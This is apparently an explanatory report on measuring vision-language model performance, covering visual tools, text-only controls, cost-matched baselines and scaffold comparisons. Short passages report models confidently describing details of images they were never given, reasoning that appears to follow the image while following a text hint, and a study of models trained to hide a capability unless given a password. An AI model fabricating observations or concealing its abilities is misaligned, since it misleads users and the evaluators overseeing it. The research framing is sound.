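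In one published run, Fable 5 zoomed in twice, the second time on a square 50 pixels wide. At the largest size the model accepts, that square becomes 1,932 pixels wide, and the 8-pixel gap grows to about 300 pixels, or 11 patches. Part of this benefit may not require a tool. The original chart used only 1,344 of the 4,784 available tokens, so the program could have nearly doubled the chart's width and height before sending it to the model. A baseline with the enlarged chart would show how much of the benefit depends on the model choosing where to look.

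A model can zoom in on an image and still misread it. Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, answered the same question correctly in only one of ten runs with the zoom tool. Yasser and Abrams had tuned the example to Fable 5, so it exaggerates the difference between the two models.

### From written programs to trained models

Researchers built systems of this kind before VLMs could run the loop themselves. In VisProg (2022), by Gupta and Kembhavi, and ViperGPT (2023), by Surís, Menon and Vondrick, a language model read the question and wrote a program without access to the image. The program called vision models to find objects, crop them or answer questions about them. The language model finished writing before any of these calls ran, so it couldn't revise the program if it didn't suit the image. V* (2023), by Wu and Xie, had a VLM list the objects it needed but couldn't find, then searched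 the image for them piece by piece. This is the guided search that scored below chance in the SeeingEye comparison.

Laboratories later trained models to run the loop. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, can crop, zoom and rotate an image while reasoning. OpenAI reported 95.7% for o3 on the benchmark Wu and Xie built for V*, which asks about small details in large photographs. In January 2026, Google introduced "agentic vision" for Gemini 3 Flash, which lets the model write and run Python code to crop, measure or annotate an image. Google reported a gain of 5 to 10% on most vision benchmarks.

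Some products now include a zoom tool as standard. Zooming is one of the 17 tools Anthropic gives Claude for operating a computer, along with taking screenshots and clicking. Yasser and Abrams point out that developers may not need to build a zoom tool, because a model that can run code will typically write its own script to crop and enlarge images.

### Chartography with and without tools

The top score in the first Chartography results, 45%, came from a test without tools. A closer look might correct many of the errors that Surge AI found. In a Sankey diagram, where the width of each band shows the size of a flow, every model found the largest flow into one sector and missed three thinner flows beside it. Longer reasoning often preserved a misreading in Surge AI's tests, perhaps because it gives the model more text but no new view of the chart.

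Anthropic has tested several models on the same 100 questions with and without tools. The table combines results from Yasser and Abrams with those in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. A system card is the report on capabilities and safety that a developer publishes with a new model.

| Model | Tools | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
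|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Zoom | 13% | 44% | 31 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Zoom | 29% | 73% | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Crop and code | 17.0% | 75.0% | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Crop and code | 29.6% | 83.0% | 53.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Crop and code | 36.0% | 85.2% | 49.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Crop and code | 36.6% | 84.2% | 47.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Crop and code | 42.6% | 86.2% | 43.6 |

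Yasser and Abrams ran each question once per model and condition, with zoom as the only tool. For the system cards, Anthropic ran every question five times at the highest reasoning effort. In its tests with tools, the model had a cropping tool and a container, an isolated environment where it could run code on the image file.

These gains are far too large to be due to chance. The smallest is 31 points, while the standard error of a single run through 100 questions is about 4.5 points at these scores. The table also happens to include a repeat of the system-card test, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, which should hardly matter for reading charts. Their scores differ by 0.6 points without tools and 1.0 point with them.

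Fable 5 appears twice, scoring 29% and 36.6% without tools, a difference probably due to reasoning effort, chance or both. It gained 44 points with the zoom tool alone and 47.6 points with cropping and code, so most of the improvement seems to come from enlarging parts of the chart. Only a test that held reasoning effort constant could confirm this.

Fable 5.1 failed 57.4% of the tasks without tools and 13.8% with them. Cropping an image doesn't teach a model an engineering convention, such as the one in the stone-apron task. If tools can't make up for not knowing a convention, that ignorance can explain this model's failures on at most about 14% of the tasks. Most of its failures without tools must have come from something that tools could correct, such as misreading a value or missing a line.

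Scores from different tables should be compared with care. Fable 5.1's 86.2% is higher than Gemini 4 Argon's leading score on Surge AI's list, but Surge AI's standard test provides no tools, and Fable 5.1 does far worse on it. These comparisons don't include Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5.2. Anthropic's November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), lists vision among the improvements.

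#### What the extra accuracy costs

The zoom tool raised the average cost of a question from $0.08 to $0.95 for Fable 5 and from $0.02 to $0.64 for Sonnet 5. One reason is that each new request includes the whole conversation so far. If the first image and every crop cost t tokens each, a run with n zooms processes

t × (1 + 2 + … + (n + 1)) = t × (n + 1)(n + 2) / 2

image tokens in total. At the maximum of 4,784 tokens per image, two zooms bring the total to 28,704 tokens, and ten zooms bring it to 315,744. Developers can store the repeated part of a conversation at a lower price, and Yasser and Abrams did this, so the bill grows more slowly than the token count.

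Anthropic nevertheless says tools are generally a more cost-effective way to raise scores than longer reasoning alone. On Chartography, Opus 5 did significantly better with tools than without them at the same or lower cost. This is compatible with the twelvefold increase for Fable 5, because Yasser and Abrams compared the tool with a single cheap call, while the system card also includes expensive calls in which the model reasons at length about the same view of the chart.

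Using a cheaper model doesn't necessarily save money either. Sonnet 5 with the zoom tool scored 44%, well above Fable 5 without it, but it cost eight times as much per question.

### Checking a design and reading a document

The two system cards report similar pairs of scores for other visual tasks. BenchCAD shows a model several views of an industrial part and asks for a program that builds the part in three dimensions. The grader divides space into small cubes, called voxels, and compares the set A that the correct part fills with the set B that the model's part fills:

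IoU = (number of voxels in both A and B) / (number of voxels in A or B or both).

A perfect copy scores 1, and a part that doesn't overlap the correct one scores 0. GDP.pdf, from Surge AI, has 100 tasks based on professional documents, such as working through a dosage table that spans several pages or reconciling figures from different quarterly reports.

| Model | BenchCAD, without tools | BenchCAD, with tools | GDP.pdf, without tools | GDP.pdf, with tools |
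|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.277 | 0.521 | 77.5% | 84.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.366 | 0.821 | 83.4% | 85.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.376 | 0.675 | 82.7% | 87.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.437 | 0.843 | 85.4% | 85.1% |

On BenchCAD, tools more than doubled Opus 5's score, probably for a different reason than on Chartography. A model without tools can't see what shape its program produces before submitting it, but a model with a container can run the program, draw the result and compare it with the views it was given. Anthropic links the improvement to tools that let the model check intermediate results visually. The gain therefore reflects the model's ability to find and correct mistakes as well as its ability to see detail.

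BenchCAD also had two faults that could lower a score even when the model made no mistake. The original prompt mixed up the labels for all four camera positions, so a model could lose points by following them. The original grader also returned an error for some valid shapes because of the form the program supplied them in. Anthropic corrected both faults, and BenchCAD's developers have adopted the corrections.

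On GDP.pdf, tools raised Opus 4.8's score by 7.3 points, Fable 5's by 4.4 and Opus 5's by 2.1, but made no real difference for Fable 5.1. The gains may have been limited because most of these tasks depend on finding and comparing passages, and an enlarged view does little to help with that. The models also met more than three quarters of the grading criteria without tools, so they had less room for improvement than on Chartography.

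#### Why GDP.pdf scores are hard to compare

The GDP.pdf figures above are mean criteria pass rates. This is the share of grading criteria that an answer meets, averaged over the tasks. A strict pass rate, which counts a task only if the answer meets all its criteria, can be far lower for the same answers. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, a set of tasks from legal practice, Opus 5 met 93.7% of the criteria on average but met all of them on only 23.6% of the tasks.

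Arithmetic explains most of this gap. If a task has k criteria and the model meets each with probability c, independently of the others, it meets them all with probability cᵏ. The median legal task has 56 criteria, so a model that meets each with probability 0.937 would meet them all about 3% of the time. The actual strict rate is higher, probably because the model's mistakes cluster in some tasks and leave others free of errors.

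Besides using different metrics, Surge AI graded the answers to GDP.pdf with Gemini 3 Flash, while Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.7. Surge AI left out documents that exceeded the size limit, while Anthropic shortened them. Anthropic also found that its test program had been unnecessarily cutting documents of more than 100 pages. Scores rose significantly after it fixed this, so it ran the earlier models again. A GDP.pdf score from one of Anthropic's earlier publications can therefore be lower than the figure in the table, even for the same model and metric, and it would be wrong to attribute that difference to tools.

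Scores also depend on the form in which a model receives a document. On the harder part of OfficeQA, a benchmark about old US Treasury bulletins, Mythos 5 scored 67.1% when Anthropic gave it the documents as extracted text, along with tools for running code. Databricks, which made the benchmark, gave Fable 5 the documents as images, and it scored 57.9%. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same underlying model, so most of the nine-point difference probably comes from the test set-up.

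### Whether tools bring models closer together

In the system cards, tools reduced the differences between models' scores on Chartography. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 fell from 25.6 points without tools to 11.2 points with them. The order of the four models did not change (counting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one).

Some of this narrowing could be due to scores bunching together as they approach 100%. Comparing the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), largely avoids this problem. Fable 5.1's odds were 3.6 times those of Opus 4.8 without tools and 2.1 times with tools, so the gap narrowed on this measure too.

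Yasser and Abrams found the opposite for Sonnet 5 and Fable 5. The gap between them grew from 16 points without the zoom tool to 29 points with it, and the odds ratio in Fable 5's favor rose from 2.7 to 3.4. This increase in the odds ratio is modest and could be noise, since each score comes from a single run. Still, the results show no sign that the tool helped Sonnet 5 catch up.

On BenchCAD, tools widened the gap between the best and worst scores from 0.16 to 0.32. Opus 5 scored slightly below Fable 5 without tools but 0.15 above it with them. On GDP.pdf, tools narrowed the gap between the best and worst scores from 7.9 points to 2.3, and Fable 5.1 went from first place to third. The scores with tools are so close that this ranking means little.

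A tool seems to narrow the gap between models' scores when it supplies what the weaker models lack, such as a clear view of a thin line, but it can widen the gap when using it well requires a further skill. On BenchCAD, a model has to notice how its part differs from the target and then rewrite the program, and models may differ more in this than in writing a first attempt. This is an interpretation, since the system cards don't break down the errors. But the BenchCAD results do show that how models rank without tools can fail to predict how they rank with them.

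### What a score without tools measures

A VLM that requests crops is still a pipeline in the sense used here. Each call produces coordinates or code, ordinary software outside the model carries out the request, and the result enters the next prompt. Training has moved the decisions about when and where to look again from the scaffold into the model.

Results from a single prompt are easy to misread when the developer runs the tool loop on its own servers. The user sends one prompt and receives one answer, but the model may have looked at the image a dozen times in between. Two evaluators could both report results from "a single prompt" even if only one had turned the tools off, as the single-prompt baseline requires.

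A score without tools measures how well a model can answer from one view at a limited resolution. This is useful for applications that need fast, cheap answers or can't run code, but it is a poor guide to what the model can do in a normal computing environment. Opus 4.8 scored 17.0% on Chartography without tools and 75.0% once it could crop the images and run code on them. From the first score alone, readers could easily have concluded that it couldn't read professional charts. Unlike the gain in Be My Eyes, this one doesn't depend on another model's ability, because Opus 4.8 itself selected what to enlarge and calculate.

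Training a model to use tools could have taught it to rely on a closer look and to put less effort into the first one. Its score without tools would then understate even its ability to read an image in one pass. The available scores give no sign of a large effect. Without tools, the score rose from 17.0% for Opus 4.8 to 29.6% for Opus 5, and from 36.6% for Fable 5 to 42.6% for Fable 5.1, though it might have risen faster with different training.

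A high score with tools also doesn't show how much the model relied on its own vision. If a model writes a program that finds every red pixel in a column and converts its position to a value, the system has read the chart, but the program did part of the reading. This distinction doesn't matter to an evaluator who only wants to know whether the system can extract data from charts. The zoom-only test is more informative about visual perception, because the model still has to read the enlarged image itself. Fable 5 scored 73% on that test, so its 29% without the tool mostly reflected the difficulty of reading the whole chart at once.

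## Gains that do not show better use of the image

A chain can outscore a single model without getting more information from the image, and each possible explanation needs a separate control. The chain's language model may guess answers well from the wording of the questions, or the chain may write more tokens before it answers. Its designers may also have tried many versions and published the one that happened to score highest.

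### Answering from the words alone

*How Much Vision Does Multimodal Reasoning Need?* introduces the Vision-Stripping Test, which measures how much a text-only reasoner gains from different accounts of an image. The test keeps the reasoner (Qwen3-8B), questions, answer options and grading the same and changes only the account, which ranges from nothing to the output of a full chain. In the full chain, Qwen2.5-VL-3B inspects the image with tools in up to three steps before Qwen3-8B answers.

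| What Qwen3-8B received | MMMU | MMMU-Pro, standard | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the image | 46.2% | 31.0% | 1.0% |
| Text recognised in the image | 44.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| Text, tables, layout and measurements | 50.2% | 39.0% | 15.0% |
| Caption written without the question | 55.4% | 40.0% | 21.0% |
| Caption written for the question | 51.1% | 42.0% | 29.0% |
| Output of the full chain | 63.0% | 47.0% | 33.0% |
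| For comparison: Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone, with image | 48.3% | 25.8% | 40.0% |

On MMMU, Qwen3-8B without images came within about two points of the VLM with images, and on MMMU-Pro it scored higher than the VLM. SeeingEye combines the same two models but lacked this control. SeeingEye beat the VLM, its perceiver, by 18.8 points on the standard MMMU-Pro questions, and Qwen3-8B could have provided about five of those points without any description of the image.

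ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, shows the opposite pattern. Almost none of its questions could be answered from the text alone, so nearly all of the chain's 33% depended on the image, and the VLM scored higher by itself. The chain's large leads came on benchmarks where Qwen3-8B already scored well from the text. Guessing from the text doesn't explain all of those leads, because the chain's output still added 16.8 points on MMMU. Those benchmarks also require more reasoning than ChartQA, and Qwen3-8B provides the chain's reasoning.

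The 46.2% figure is more reliable than the comparisons around it. The VLM's scores on MMMU and MMMU-Pro match SeeingEye's to two decimal places, so the doubts about those weak baselines apply here too. The VLM also answered in about five tokens, while Qwen3-8B wrote about 3,000 per MMMU question even without an image. The paper reports using the same questions for every row, but its error margins are consistent with 500 questions for the text-only MMMU score and only 100 for the full chain.

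#### Leaving out the image without notice

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran the text-only control on frontier models, removing the images but keeping prompts that told the model to answer from the image provided. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 858 of 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions correctly (49.6%), compared with 68.0% when it had the images. Random choice among four options would give about 25%. Newer models can evidently still answer many of the questions that survived MMMU-Pro's text-only filter without the images.

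Models often don't mention that an image is missing. When Asadi and colleagues gave the models a separate set of 200 questions without images, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Reading a model's reasoning therefore can't replace the control. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) also reports that reasoning can look as if it follows the image when it follows a misleading hint in the text.

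GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the image was removed without notice. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the notice in 23 subjects and worse in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the notice makes the model more conservative, and that without it the model also exploits hidden patterns in the questions. Whatever the cause, an image-free control that includes the notice may underestimate how well a model can answer from the text alone. The Vision-Stripping Test uses such a notice, so its figure of 46.2% could be too low.

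Some of these patterns are specific to the dataset rather than the subject. Asadi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored every frontier model they tested and beat radiologists by more than ten points on average. A text-only score may require even less skill. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), three VLMs without images scored 43% on one task and 51% on another by giving the same answer to every question in the task. Comparing these scores with the score for always choosing the most common answer would reveal this.

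#### Why "answerable without the image" can be misleading

Asadi and colleagues divide each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them, and report average ratios of 70 to 80%. Both accuracies include lucky guesses, which inflate the ratio. If a model either knows the answer or picks one of N options at random, the share it knows is

k = (A − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N),

where A is its accuracy. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMMU-Pro, k is 33% without images and 57% with them. The ratio falls from 73% to 57%, which is still high.

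Luck matters even more when researchers pool several models. If M models guess at random and independently, the probability that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − 1/N)ᴹ.

Asadi and colleagues tried to clean MMMU-Pro by removing every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which removed 75% of the questions. But the same filter would remove 58% of a four-option test if all three models guessed at random, so the 75% is a poor measure of how many questions can be answered from the text alone.

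*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (Joshi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the DatBench tests, reports that models could answer over 70% of VQA-v2 questions without seeing the image. This figure overstates what one model can do without the image, because the paper tested 27 models, with 1 to 10 billion parameters each, and counted a question if any of them got it right. Many VQA-v2 questions have a yes-or-no answer, and 27 independent guesses at such a question would almost certainly include a correct one. A single model does much worse. For example, the text model in Plug-and-Play VQA scored 33.4% without captions.

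The average difference between scores with and without images is more informative. Joshi and colleagues found a difference of 60.2 points on counting tasks but only 13.0 on mathematics. The small difference on mathematics is a reason to be careful about the large gains chains have made on MathVision, where a better language model can raise the score a lot without better perception.

Repeating the control without images helps separate lucky guesses from answers the model can reliably infer from the text. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on 522 visual tasks with the images or videos and 6.6% without them. Without them, it passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 4 all three times. In one lucky case, it correctly answered that a rower had passed behind another boat, then changed its answer on the next two attempts.

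A model that can reliably answer a question from the text alone may still use the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares answers with and without the image, but treats the result only as a proxy for what the model relied on, which the output alone can't show.

### How answer options help

Multiple-choice options can make up for a vague description. In the sedge example from Be My Eyes, GPT-4 would have had to name the family without the options, using a description that fits many plants.

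To measure this kind of help, Joshi and colleagues removed the answer options from AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams. The models wrote their own answers, and a language model judged whether these matched the correct ones. Average accuracy across the 27 models fell from 77.56% to 40.53%.

Random guessing explains only a small part of this drop. A model that knew about 70% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score 77.56%, so guessing accounts for about 7.5 of the 37 points. Options also let a model eliminate wrong answers, and they show what kind of answer the question requires. Some of the drop may not reflect ability, since a question can be ambiguous without its options. Joshi and colleagues kept the options in several other benchmarks for this reason.

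In those cases, evaluators can use circular evaluation. They ask each question several times with the options in different positions, and give credit only if the model is right every time. With four options and four rotations, a model that guesses at random has a (1/4)⁴ chance of getting credit, or about 0.4%, instead of 25%. This also catches a model that favours one position. That matters for tests like the multiple-choice version of a volume task in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, where the correct option is always third.

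Circular evaluation also penalises ordinary mistakes more heavily. A model that is right 90% of the time, independently on each of four rotations, would score only 66%. The method also doesn't detect a model that identifies the answer from the text alone, because moving the options doesn't change their wording.

### Comparing systems at equal cost

A chain usually uses far more tokens than the single model call it is compared with. In the Vision-Stripping Test, the full chain used 5,784 tokens per MMMU question, seven times as many as the VLM alone. On the standard MMMU-Pro questions, it used 22 times as many.

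More computation can raise scores without more use of the image. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis, 2026) applied nine methods of using extra computation, developed for language models, to vision-language models on six benchmarks. Small models that already performed well improved by up to about 30%, often enough to overtake larger ones. But the models took in visual information early in their reasoning, and the image contributed much less after that.

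An equal-cost comparison gives the baseline the same budget as the chain. If the chain costs c₁ per question and a single-prompt answer costs c₀, the baseline can produce

m = c₁ / c₀, rounded down,

answers to each question and return the most common one. In the MMMU example, m is 7. The model needs some randomness so that its answers differ, and money is a better unit than tokens if the two systems use models with different prices.

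Suppose a question has two options and the model answers correctly with probability p, independently each time. A majority vote over five answers is correct with probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)².

If each answer is independently correct with probability p, the chance that most of five answers are correct is 68% for p = 0.6 and 32% for p = 0.4. Voting therefore helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. *Perception First* (2026) reports results on video questions that fit this pattern. Voting over five answers raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score by 2.6 points and lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's by 1.7, though changes this small may be noise.

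Repeated sampling can be a hard baseline to beat. On text problems in mathematics and science, *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that majority voting outperformed more complicated methods, including one that combines several models. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025) found that repeated sampling improved open VLMs, but prompting them to revise their own answers often made the results worse. A baseline that uses its extra compute for self-correction could therefore make a chain look better than it should.

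#### Visual systems against repeated sampling

*Visual Para-Thinker++* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind. Visual Para-Thinker follows several lines of reasoning about an image in parallel and combines them, while the baseline takes a majority vote over four answers. With 7-billion-parameter models, Visual Para-Thinker scored 74.0 on counting, against 71.3 for voting, and 82.2 on visual search, against 75.6. The advantage on visual search suggests that the system's gains don't come only from extra attempts. But sampling four answers may not take the same compute as running the parallel system, so the two are only roughly matched.

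If a system combines different models, its measured gain also depends on which model is sampled for comparison. *Seeing Before Agreeing* (2026) compares a committee of three VLMs with repeated sampling of its strongest member, Qwen3-VL. If a weaker member were sampled instead, the committee's measured gain would include improvement that users could get just by choosing the best model.

Many tests of visual tools don't show whether the tools would still help if the model without them used as much computation. *VLM-in-Sandbox* (2026) gives VLMs a workspace for processing images, and its complete system beat a single call to the model in 27 of 28 combinations of model and benchmark. Access to tools increased token use roughly tenfold, but the paper compares efficiency only with a simpler tool set-up, which the complete system beat with fewer tokens. This is good evidence for its way of organising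 the tools, but a vote among ten ordinary answers might have closed part of the gap between the single call and the complete system. *VRIQ* (2026) acknowledges this difficulty in its test of o3, since the tools added computation and calculation as well as cropping and zooming.

Anthropic's Chartography results are stronger evidence on this point. Tools raised Opus 5's score without raising its cost, so extra computation alone can't explain the improvement.

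#### Separating tools from training

If researchers train a model to use visual tools and its score rises, the training may have improved the model even without the tools. The total gain is

(U₁ − U₀) + [(W₁ − U₁) − (W₀ − U₀)],

where U is the score without tools, W the score with them, and 0 and 1 mark the model before and after training. The first part is improvement in the model itself. The second is the increase in what the tools add. Together they equal W₁ − W₀.

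According to *Thinking Once Is Enough* (2026), Ma and colleagues (2026) made a similar split by testing a model with and without tools at different stages of its training. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) reports that, in their results, more than 70% of the gain came from the model's own reasoning. A simpler control tests only the finished model with and without tools. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) does this for six published models on seven benchmarks, replacing the tool instructions with a plain prompt and leaving their weights unchanged.

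### Picking the winner on the test questions

Designers usually test several versions of a pipeline, varying the prompts, the number of turns and the models, then report the version with the highest score. On average, that score overstates the version's true performance, because it probably reflects chance as well as quality.

Suppose ten pipelines all have a true accuracy of p = 50%, and each answers n = 100 questions. The standard error of each score is

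σ = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.25/100) = 0.05,

or 5 points. The score of pipeline i is approximately p + σZᵢ, where Zᵢ is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The best score is then p + σ × max(Z₁, …, Z₁₀). If the pipelines' errors are independent, the expected maximum is

E[max Z] = ∫ z × 10 φ(z) Φ(z)⁹ dz ≈ 1.54,

where φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ(z) is the probability of a draw below z. The factor 10 appears because any of the pipelines can come first, and Φ(z)⁹ is the probability that the other nine score lower. The expected best score is therefore 5 × 1.54 = 7.7 points too high. A designer would typically report about 58% for a pipeline that is no better than the other nine.

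Pipelines that answer the same questions tend to make some of the same errors. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which reduces it to 5.4 points for ρ = 0.5. Using more questions also reduces the excess, to 2.4 points with 1,000 questions and independent errors.

Designers can avoid this bias by selecting a pipeline on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. The new questions did not influence the choice, so the winner's expected score on them is its true accuracy, 50% in this example. Designers also need to select the baseline's prompt this way, because comparing the best of ten pipelines with the only prompt anyone tried would favour the pipelines. Splitting 100 questions in half makes the reported score less precise, raising its standard error to about 7 points.

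Choosing a model for each category of question is especially risky on small tests. *Perception First* describes a version of its pipeline that sent each of four categories of question to a different model. This choice of models overfitted, which the paper attributes to noise in a test of only 172 questions.

### What a credible comparison needs

To show that a chain makes better use of images than a single model, researchers need several results on the same questions, none of which they used to design or select either system:

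- the chain and the strongest single model, both with the image and with equal budgets
- both systems without the image, with the prompts otherwise unchanged
- the reasoner alone without the image, to show what it brings to the chain
- both systems with open answers or rotated options, if the original test is multiple-choice
- for a model trained to use tools, the same trained model with the tools turned off

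Let C and V be the scores of the chain and the single model with the image, and C₀ and V₀ their scores without it. The difference

(C − C₀) − (V − V₀)

shows whether the image adds more to the chain's score than to the single model's. In Be My Eyes, the image added 5.9 points to DeepSeek-R1's score on MathVision, through its perceiver, and 7.6 to GPT-4o's, so the pair's lead came from DeepSeek-R1's better text-only score. The measure can be unfair to a system that already answers most questions from the text, since the image has less left to add. An oracle description can show how much room for better perception remains.

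Researchers should also compare the systems question by question. If the chain correctly answers b questions that the single model gets wrong, and the single model correctly answers d that the chain gets wrong, the chain's gain on n questions is (b − d)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + d)/n. With n = 200, b = 30 and d = 14, the gain is 8 percentage points and the standard error is 3.3. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of about 5 points and could hide a real gain.

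Answering from the text can still be a useful ability if the real task offers the same clues. A doctor who sends a scan to a specialist often includes the patient's age and symptoms, and a system that uses them well is more helpful than one that ignores them. But real cases don't include four answer options or the patterns in one benchmark's questions. A system that answers from the text alone also gives similar answers for patients with the same description, so it will tend to miss the one whose scan is unusual. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose skin images without attaching them, melanoma was one of its common answers.

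## Estimating how much a single prompt understates

If a system answers a question correctly without guessing, remembering the answer or inferring it from the wording, it has the ability to answer that question. A wrong answer shows only that this set-up didn't produce the right one. Evaluators can therefore establish only a minimum size for the elicitation gap. If a better scaffold raises the score by ten points, for example, the gap is at least ten points, but failing to find a better scaffold doesn't prove that none exists.

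### Why a measured score is a lower bound

Evaluators try only some of the scaffolds that a budget allows, so the highest true accuracy among those they try is a lower bound on what the system can achieve within that budget. A measured score can exceed the true accuracy by luck. If a system answers 45 of 100 questions correctly, evaluators can be 95% confident only that its accuracy with that scaffold is above about 37%.

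The bound also applies only to the tasks in the test. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) warns that benchmarks can overestimate how well a model does elsewhere, because their tasks often resemble those that developers train on. A model could therefore do worse in an analyst's job than its score on chart questions suggests.

A failure is still some evidence that the ability is missing. Let h be the probability, before the test, that the system can do the task with some set-up within the budget, and let m be the probability that the test misses an ability the system has. After a failure, the probability that the system has the ability is

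h·m / (h·m + 1 − h).

If h = 0.5, failing a thorough test with m = 0.05 lowers the probability that the system has the capability to about 5%. With m = 0.6, the probability falls only to 38%. Some tests have an even higher m. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 75.0% on Chartography with tools and 17.0% without them, so the test without tools missed at least 77% of what the model could do. At m = 0.77, a failure would lower the probability from 50% to only about 44%.

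Evaluators rarely know m. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) says the field has no principled way to quantify "how hard we tried" and no way to put an upper bound on a model's capabilities through evaluations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that performance depends heavily on the prompt and examples, which makes it hard to prove that a system can't do a given task.

One way to estimate m is to plant an ability in a model and try to recover it. *The Elicitation Game* trained language models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password, then tested how well elicitation techniques recovered it. The model's true ability is known in such a test, but a technique that overcomes deliberate hiding may not help a model that misreads a chart.

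### The same questions under three scaffolds

The most direct way to look for missing performance is to try several scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* did this with five models in June 2026, following a preregistered plan. It used 53 easier (Level 1) and 86 harder (Level 2) GAIA questions, with three attempts at each.

ReAct, the simplest of the three scaffolds, is a loop in which the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, one model plays three roles: it writes a plan, carries it out with tools, and judges whether the answer needs more work. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a complete plan without tools, then follows it in a fresh prompt. On Level 2, the percentages of correct answers were:

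| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 |

The best scaffold differed by model. All three Claude models did best with planner-actor-rater, while Gemini and GPT-5.5 did best with planner-then-executor, which was Haiku's worst scaffold. The top model also changed with the scaffold. GPT-5.5 led with ReAct, Opus with planner-actor-rater, and Gemini with planner-then-executor.

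Some of these differences are less certain than they look because the table leaves out runs that ended after an error in Anthropic's web-fetching service, including 43 of Opus's 258 planner-actor-rater runs. Opus would have scored 86.4% if all 43 had succeeded and 69.8% if all had failed. Its advantage with planner-actor-rater over ReAct is therefore between 14 and 31 points, and its lead over GPT-5.5 with planner-actor-rater could disappear.

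Unlike the other two scaffolds, ReAct also had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. The two planning scaffolds shared the same tools, so they give the cleanest comparison. Haiku scored 26 points higher with planner-actor-rater, while Gemini scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor. Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance, so the best scaffold seems to depend on the model even when the tools are the same.

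The last column in the table is the best of three scores minus the worst, so chance alone can produce a gap. Judging from the study's error margins, that gap would average about 4.5 points if the three scaffolds were equally good. GPT-5.5's gap of 5.8 points is therefore weak evidence that its scaffold mattered, but the other models' gaps of 17 to 28 points are far larger than chance would produce.

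Extra work by the models doesn't explain the gains either. On Level 2, the models averaged 22.0 tool calls per attempt with ReAct, 8.8 with planner-actor-rater and 6.4 with planner-then-executor. They also wrote fewer tokens with the two planning scaffolds.

The study predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. Among the Claude models, this was true on Level 1, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but on Level 2 Opus had the largest gap. Opus may have had less room to improve on the easier Level 1 questions. All five models ran with reasoning modes off, so even the best score for each may be well below what it can reach.

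Other evidence suggests that specialised scaffolds add little for strong models on some tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), neither Claude Code nor Codex outperformed METR's default scaffolds when running Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that adding hand-designed structure to a plain coding agent often lowers performance. It suggests that developers now train models inside plain agents like this, so the models have already learned much of what a scaffold used to provide.

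The two findings are compatible if a scaffold helps mainly where training hasn't prepared the model for the task. Either way, trying several scaffolds can't show how much the model would gain from something none of them provides. If three scaffolds all lack a zoom tool, their scores may agree closely and all be far too low.

### Oracles, training and extra attempts

Replacing one component's output with correct answers, called an oracle, shows how much that component's errors lower the whole system's score. If a chain scores 55% with its own perceiver and 84% with correct descriptions, imperfect perception accounts for up to 29 points. This difference isn't an elicitation gap, because there may be no available perceiver that accurate, and a clear description can also make the reasoning easier. Replacing one component at a time can also miss problems. If the perceiver misreads a chart and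 the reasoner would have failed even with a correct reading, correcting either one alone still leaves the final answer wrong.

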